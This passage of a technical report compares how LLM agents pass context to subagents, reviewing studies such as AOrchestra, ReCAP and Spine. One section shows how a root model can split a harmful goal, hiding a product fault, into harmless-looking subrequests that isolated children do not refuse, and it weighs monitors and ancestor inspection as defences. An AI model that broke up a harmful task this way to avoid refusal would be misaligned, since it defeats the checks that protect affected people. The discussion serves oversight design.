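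Yan argued that the parent can't just write better requests because working with another engineer requires keeping track of what they know and what they still need to hear, and models were not yet good at this. If he is right, the case for passing full context should weaken as models improve.

Running everything in sequence also fills the context window on long tasks. Cognition had argued for sharing full traces, but for its longest tasks it trained a separate model to pick out the important information from earlier work and pass that on instead.

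Cognition (2026) revised its position in April 2026, announcing that circumstances had changed and that Devin now used multiple agents for "a few specific flows". According to a summary by gu-log, one of these is a reviewer that starts with a clean context and finds an average of two bugs per proposed code change, about 58% of them severe. The general rule, according to the summary, is that a single thread does all the writing while other agents contribute advice. It is unclear how strictly this rule applies to another flow, in which one Devin manages several others. Cognition says each managed Devin starts with a clean slate and its own command line and test runner, because quality suffers when one session accumulates too much context.

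Whether isolation hurts seems to depend mostly on the task. In *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*, Floyd contrasts the Flappy Bird clone with a request to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The board members can be found through separate searches, none of which depends on decisions made in another, but the clone's bird, pipes and background have to match in style and scale.

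### Self-contained subquestions

A subquestion is self-contained if the right answer to it doesn't depend on anything in the parent's context that the subquestion leaves out. Let *r*(*q*, *c*) be the answer that a parent with context *c* needs when it asks *q*. Then *q* is self-contained over a set of contexts if

*r*(*q*, *c*) = *r*(*q*, *c′*) for every *c* and *c′* in the set.

An isolated child's answer to *q* is invariant to the parent's context, but the answer the parent needs can depend on that context. If two parents need different answers to the same *q*, the child must be wrong for at least one of them. If the two are equally likely to ask, no isolated child can be right more than half the time, however capable it is.

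The question "What is 1505700 + 250950 + 5019?" is self-contained, but "Change the color to red", the follow-up message from the earlier discussion of caching, depends on context that an isolated subcall doesn't have. Most failures are harder to spot because the subquestion looks complete.

Suppose the kettle manufacturer from the earlier example changed the handle in March, and the recall would cover only kettles with the new handle. The root has this information from an earlier child. It now calls a new child with the question "How many of these 40 complaints mention a hot handle?" Twelve do, but nine of those are about kettles with the old handle. The isolated child returns 12, which is correct for the question it received, but the relevant count for the recall is 3. If the root then recommends a recall based on twelve complaints, an auditor who checks the child's work against its subquestion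 will find no error.

A child call that inherited the root's context could have found the change of handle in the transcript, but it would also have read the root's draft in favour of a recall. Adding "about kettles with the new handle" to the subquestion supplies the missing constraint without passing on the draft, provided the root identifies the constraint as relevant.

A child can help by stating what it assumed, for example that it counted complaints about kettles of any age. It can also ask the parent questions, as in one of Ought's schemes, where workers exchange follow-up messages instead of a single question and answer. The child is still isolated if the log records the exchange and the tester counts the parent's reply as part of the subquestion.

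Developers can also specify in advance what a child needs. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested this with skill packages, folders of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of job. An agent can load the instructions into its own context, or it can start a subagent that reads them in a fresh context. The paper compared the two methods on 64 long tasks, using two sets of packages. People wrote the first set, which rarely stated what inputs a skill required or what it would return. With these packages, loading the instructions into the main context worked at least as well as using subagents for every model tested.

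The second set described each skill as a procedure with explicit inputs and outputs. The subagents did better with this set, especially with smaller models, and they kept their advantage as the researchers filled the main context with descriptions of irrelevant tools. The second set came from successful runs on the same tasks, so it may contain much of the solution. That doesn't favour either method, since both used the same packages, but a parent facing a new task will usually have less information.

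Using subagents increased total token use, because the parent has to repeat information it already holds. But for the stronger models, subagents lowered the largest active context on more than 80% of tasks.

### Fifty tasks with three kinds of context

*AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct comparison of isolated, inherited and selected context. Its root model does none of the work itself. It starts subagents one after another, and for each it writes an instruction, picks the tools and the model, and fills in a separate context field. The paper tests three versions on 50 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves searching the web and reading files. One version left the context field empty, one filled it with the root's entire context, and one let the root select and condense what was relevant. The subagents' model, tools and standing instructions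 were the same in all three.

The reported average scores are 86% with the instruction alone, 84% with full context and 96% with selected context. These averages don't match the reported scores for GAIA's three levels of difficulty. A score of 89.47% at level 1, for example, is 17 out of 19. Only a split of 19, 27 and 4 tasks across the levels fits all the percentages and adds up to 50, which gives the following counts.

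| Context passed to the subagent | Level 1 (of 19) | Level 2 (of 27) | Level 3 (of 4) | Total correct | Average in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 17 | 22 | 3 | 42 (84%) | 86% |
| Everything the root had | 18 | 21 | 3 | 42 (84%) | 84% |
| Selected by the root | 19 | 24 | 3 | 46 (92%) | 96% |

If the level scores are right, isolation and full inheritance tied, and selection solved four more tasks than either, which is too small a difference to show much. At best, selection solved four tasks that isolation failed and failed none that isolation solved. If chance decided each of those four tasks, one version or the other would win all four 12.5% of the time. The evidence is weaker still if selection also failed some tasks that isolation solved and made up for them elsewhere. The sample also seems to have been easy, since the program's best score on all 165 tasks in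 GAIA's validation set was 80%.

Both alternatives to selection would probably perform differently in other designs. Because the root only delegates, its full context is mostly the question and its children's reports, which is much tidier than a coding agent's transcript. The version with no context may have been at a disadvantage because a root designed to pass context in a separate field need not write self-contained instructions. Emptying that field removes information that a root designed for isolated children would have put in the instruction.

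Ruan and colleagues say the children without context lacked details from earlier steps, and the children with full context received irrelevant material. Both explanations are plausible and fit the other evidence in this report, but 50 tasks are too few to establish either.

### Putting the parent's plan back

*ReCAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues against isolation more directly. It claims that separate contexts break up information between levels of a plan, so that a program repeats the same failures. In ReCAP, all levels share one context. The model writes a complete list of subtasks and starts on the first. If that subtask is too large for a single action, the model breaks it into smaller subtasks. When a subtask ends, the program adds the parent task's latest reasoning and remaining subtasks to the end of the context, and the model revises the list. Because the program repeatedly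 adds the plan this way, the plan stays in the context even when the history grows too long and the program drops the oldest messages.

The main test was Robotouille, a simulated kitchen. In its synchronous version, every action finishes immediately. In the asynchronous version, some actions take time, so the cook has to do other things while the water runs. Each version has ten recipes, and the researchers ran each recipe ten times with GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

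| Program | What the model reads during a subtask | Synchronous (% solved) | Asynchronous (% solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCAP | Shared history, with the parent's plan put back | 70 | 53 |
| ReAct | One growing history without nested subtasks | 38 | 24 |
| ADaPT | A separate context for each subtask | 40 | 14 |

The paper's headline gains of 32% and 29% are percentage-point differences from ReAct. They aren't evidence for inheritance over isolation, because ReAct already keeps its whole history in a single context. In one run, a lettuce was on the cutting board needed for an onion. ReAct repeatedly stacked the onion on the lettuce and took it off, even though its context contained every failed attempt, while ReCAP moved the lettuce. A record of failures evidently isn't enough if the model doesn't revise its plan.

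ADaPT is the more relevant baseline, and ReCAP beat it by 30 and 39 points. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of context. ReCAP also plans further ahead, revises its plan after each step, repeats the kitchen's rules every ten calls and has special prompts for recovering from failure, and any of these could account for part of the difference. The researchers also adapted ADaPT to the kitchen themselves, and they left out THREAD, a recursive program with isolated subtasks, because they could not get it to work reliably.

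In a smaller but more direct test on one recipe, ReCAP succeeded in 80% of runs, and in 55% when the program put back less of the parent's reasoning. Judging by the percentages, there were probably 20 runs of each, or 16 successes against 11, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time. Putting back all the earlier reasoning instead of only the latest gave 70%, so there was no sign that adding the older reasoning helped.

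The benefit also depended on the length of the task. ReCAP led ReAct by 7 points on ALFWorld, a set of shorter household tasks, at about three times the cost ($118.40 against $37.89). On a fact-checking test that takes fewer than ten steps, the two had the same score.

A more recent experiment found no loss from separating contexts. Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *RobotUse*, had a model control a simulated robot arm on 40 tasks, three times each. In one condition, a main agent gave each subgoal to a subagent, along with its constraints and some relevant context, and received a report. In the other, a single agent did everything in one conversation, with the same model, tools and instructions. The version with subagents succeeded in 45.0% of runs and the single conversation in 40.8%. The difference of five runs out of 120 could easily be chance, but the single conversation used 4.9 times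 as many tokens. The experiment changed what both the main agent and the subagents read, so it can't show which change mattered. It suggests that a short handover can give a subagent most of what it needs, at least when the subagent can look at the scene for itself.

### How much inherited history later calls use

A fork is useful to the extent that the child uses what it inherits. Nobody appears to have measured this for forks, but *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much tool output agents used within single sessions. The output, such as file contents and search results, came from thousands of runs on coding and document tasks. A line counted as used if the agent later referred to a value in it, such as a file path or a number. On average, agents used 27% of the tokens, and 36% of the outputs were never used.

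This measure misses some kinds of use. If an agent reads a file, sees that the bug isn't there and moves on, the file was useful even if the agent never mentions it again. A fork that inherits the file can skip it, while an isolated child may open it a second time.

In a second analysis, the researchers had GPT-6 Luna label which earlier turns each turn depended on. They calculated that carrying only those turns into each subtask would have cut input tokens by 8% in the shortest sessions and 33% in the longest, those with more than 100,000 tokens. By this estimate, about two thirds of the input even in the longest sessions came from turns that the current step depended on, which is the better argument for inheritance. The two results are compatible because this analysis counts a whole turn as needed even if only one line of it matters. A parent that selects individual lines could cut far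 more than one that selects whole turns, but it would have to identify which lines are needed. The researchers also didn't rerun the tasks, so the calculation doesn't show that the agents would have done as well with less context.

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Spine*, did rerun the tasks. Their benchmark, SWE-Milestone, takes an agent through 98 successive changes to seven software projects. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol inside OpenAI's Codex with several ways of managing context:

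- Codex's ordinary method keeps one history and condenses it when it grows too long.
- AgentDiet trims material from the history that looks redundant or out of date.
- Recursive subagents hand every subtask to a child, which can start children of its own.
- Spine has a single agent mark the start and end of each subtask. During a subtask the agent can read the unfinished work above it, and when the subtask ends the program replaces its steps with the result.

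| Method | Score (%) | Changes that passed every test (of 98) | Average input per request (tokens) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Codex | 38.1 | 14 | 131,200 | $681 |
| AgentDiet | 36.5 | 12 | 92,800 | $1,099 |
| Recursive subagents | 42.4 | 17 | 65,300 | $1,750 |
| Spine | 42.6 | 19 | 72,300 | $461 |

A subtask in Spine inherits its parent's context, as a fork does, although no second agent is involved. Spine matched the recursive subagents' score at about a quarter of their cost. The subagents read the least per request but made 32,650 requests, compared with 8,792 for Spine. One parent made fourteen attempts to start a child and twelve calls just to wait for results. These figures reflect the overhead of delegating every subtask, not isolation alone, because Codex's subagents can also copy their parent's transcript.

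AgentDiet's result shows that an agent may repeat work when a program removes context it still needs. In one run, the agent had inspected nine source files, and the program replaced the record of that inspection with a summary. In its next response the agent reread parts of seven of the files, and later it went back to seven again. An isolated subcall also repeats work when it has to rediscover information its parent already had, although its final answer may be just as good.

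### When no node sees the whole

Isolation also has a more serious problem than wasted effort and wrong answers. A child that isn't told what its answer is for can't detect that the whole tree is doing something mistaken or harmful. Suppose the kettle's manufacturer has already decided to hide the fault. The root sends one child a request to identify complaints that a reader could blame on misuse, another a request to draft a polite reply about safe handling, and a third a request to list the customers who have contacted a lawyer. Each request is ordinary. A model given all three and the root's prompt might refuse, but each isolated child receives only its own request.

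Isolation leaves the root as the only call that can object, because only its context includes the purpose. If the root has gone wrong, or has made an honest mistake such as misreading which product the recall concerns, the subcalls below it don't have the context to detect the problem.

Ought proposed a command called "reflect" for failures that no single worker can see. The command turns the entire tree of workspaces into data that a worker can refer to in a subquestion. She might ask, for example, whether any two workspaces contradict each other. The workers who receive that question open the parts of the tree they need, so no one has to read all of it.

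The data can include the workspaces above a worker's own. In Ought's example, a worker who doesn't know which unit of measurement would be most useful can start a subcall that searches her ancestors' workspaces for the answer, instead of asking her parent. The child in the kettle example could find out about the new handle in the same way, and a child that suspected a cover-up could look for the purpose of its task.

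This is leakage by the definitions used here, and a substitution test would detect it. It is fairly harmless, though, because the command is explicit, so a log would record which nodes used it and which parts they opened. Every other node could still count as isolated unless it received something from a node that had used the command. A program that caches answers should not reuse one that depended on an inspection.

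Ought doubted that the remedy would be enough. Reasoning about a large computation when each worker sees only a small part of it is itself a large problem that the workers have to split up. If they can't split it up well, the inspection may fail for the same reasons as the work it inspects, and if they can, they may not have needed the inspection as much. The harmful case in particular has a further practical difficulty, because a child call needs some sign of a problem before it inspects anything, and a well-isolated call receives few such signs.

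Inspection can also start with the parent. Cognition's managing Devin can read the complete record of every Devin it manages, and uses this to improve how it divides the next task. The children stay isolated while they work, but this helps only if the manager can be trusted. A monitor outside the tree would avoid this weakness. It could read the root's prompt and all the subquestions together, which would be enough to flag the problem in the kettle example. Because it returns nothing to the children, it wouldn't affect their answers.

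A program could also show each child the purpose of its subquestion after the child has answered. The first call would answer the subquestion in isolation, and the program would lock that answer. A second call would then read the answer and the root's prompt, and could object to the answer but not change it. This requires an extra call per node, and any objection comes after the work is done, but the program can still withhold the result.

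### Whether selected context keeps the bounded-node claim

Most of the evidence in this section favours giving a child call more than the bare request, but little of it shows a need for the whole transcript. Passing selected context is the obvious compromise. It is compatible with the bounded-node claim if the selection is short, the log records it in full, and testers treat it as part of the subquestion.

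Under those conditions, the isolation premise holds and the size premise is barely affected. In the earlier size example, adding 500 tokens of selected context would increase each isolated node's input from 5,300 tokens to 5,800.

The insufficiency premise needs more care, because even a short selection, like the question in the multiplication example, can contain the entire problem. A tester should therefore include the selected context in the single-node check, exactly as the child received it. Passing on a constraint such as "kettles with the new handle" does not undermine the premise, but the root's question often will.

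A length limit does not prevent the bias that a leading question or one-sided evidence can introduce. The sentence "We expect to recommend a recall" is fewer than ten tokens long, and omitting a laboratory test in which the handle stayed cool makes the prompt shorter. Either could lead the child to the conclusion the parent already favoured, and the child's answer would then look like independent support.

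An auditor can measure how the parent's selection of context affects the child's answer by varying that selection. One way is to give a second model the parent's transcript without the draft conclusion, have it choose the context, and compare the child's answers under the two selections. Another is to add the material the parent left out, one piece at a time, and see whether the answer changes. Both methods require reading the parent's full context, so an auditor would probably use them on only a sample of subcalls.

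Developers could instead have the program, rather than the parent, select context by a fixed rule, as OpenAI's book summariser did with its earlier summaries. This prevents the parent from choosing context that favours its own conclusion. But the rule passes on text that the parent didn't choose, which counts as leakage, and it will sometimes include the draft conclusion or omit an essential constraint.

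The input descriptions that Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested suggest a middle option. Before the run begins, a developer could require every request to count complaints to state the product version, the dates and what counts as a match. The parent still fills in the values, but it can't leave out the version of the handle unnoticed, and a request that includes an expected result would be easy to spot in the log.
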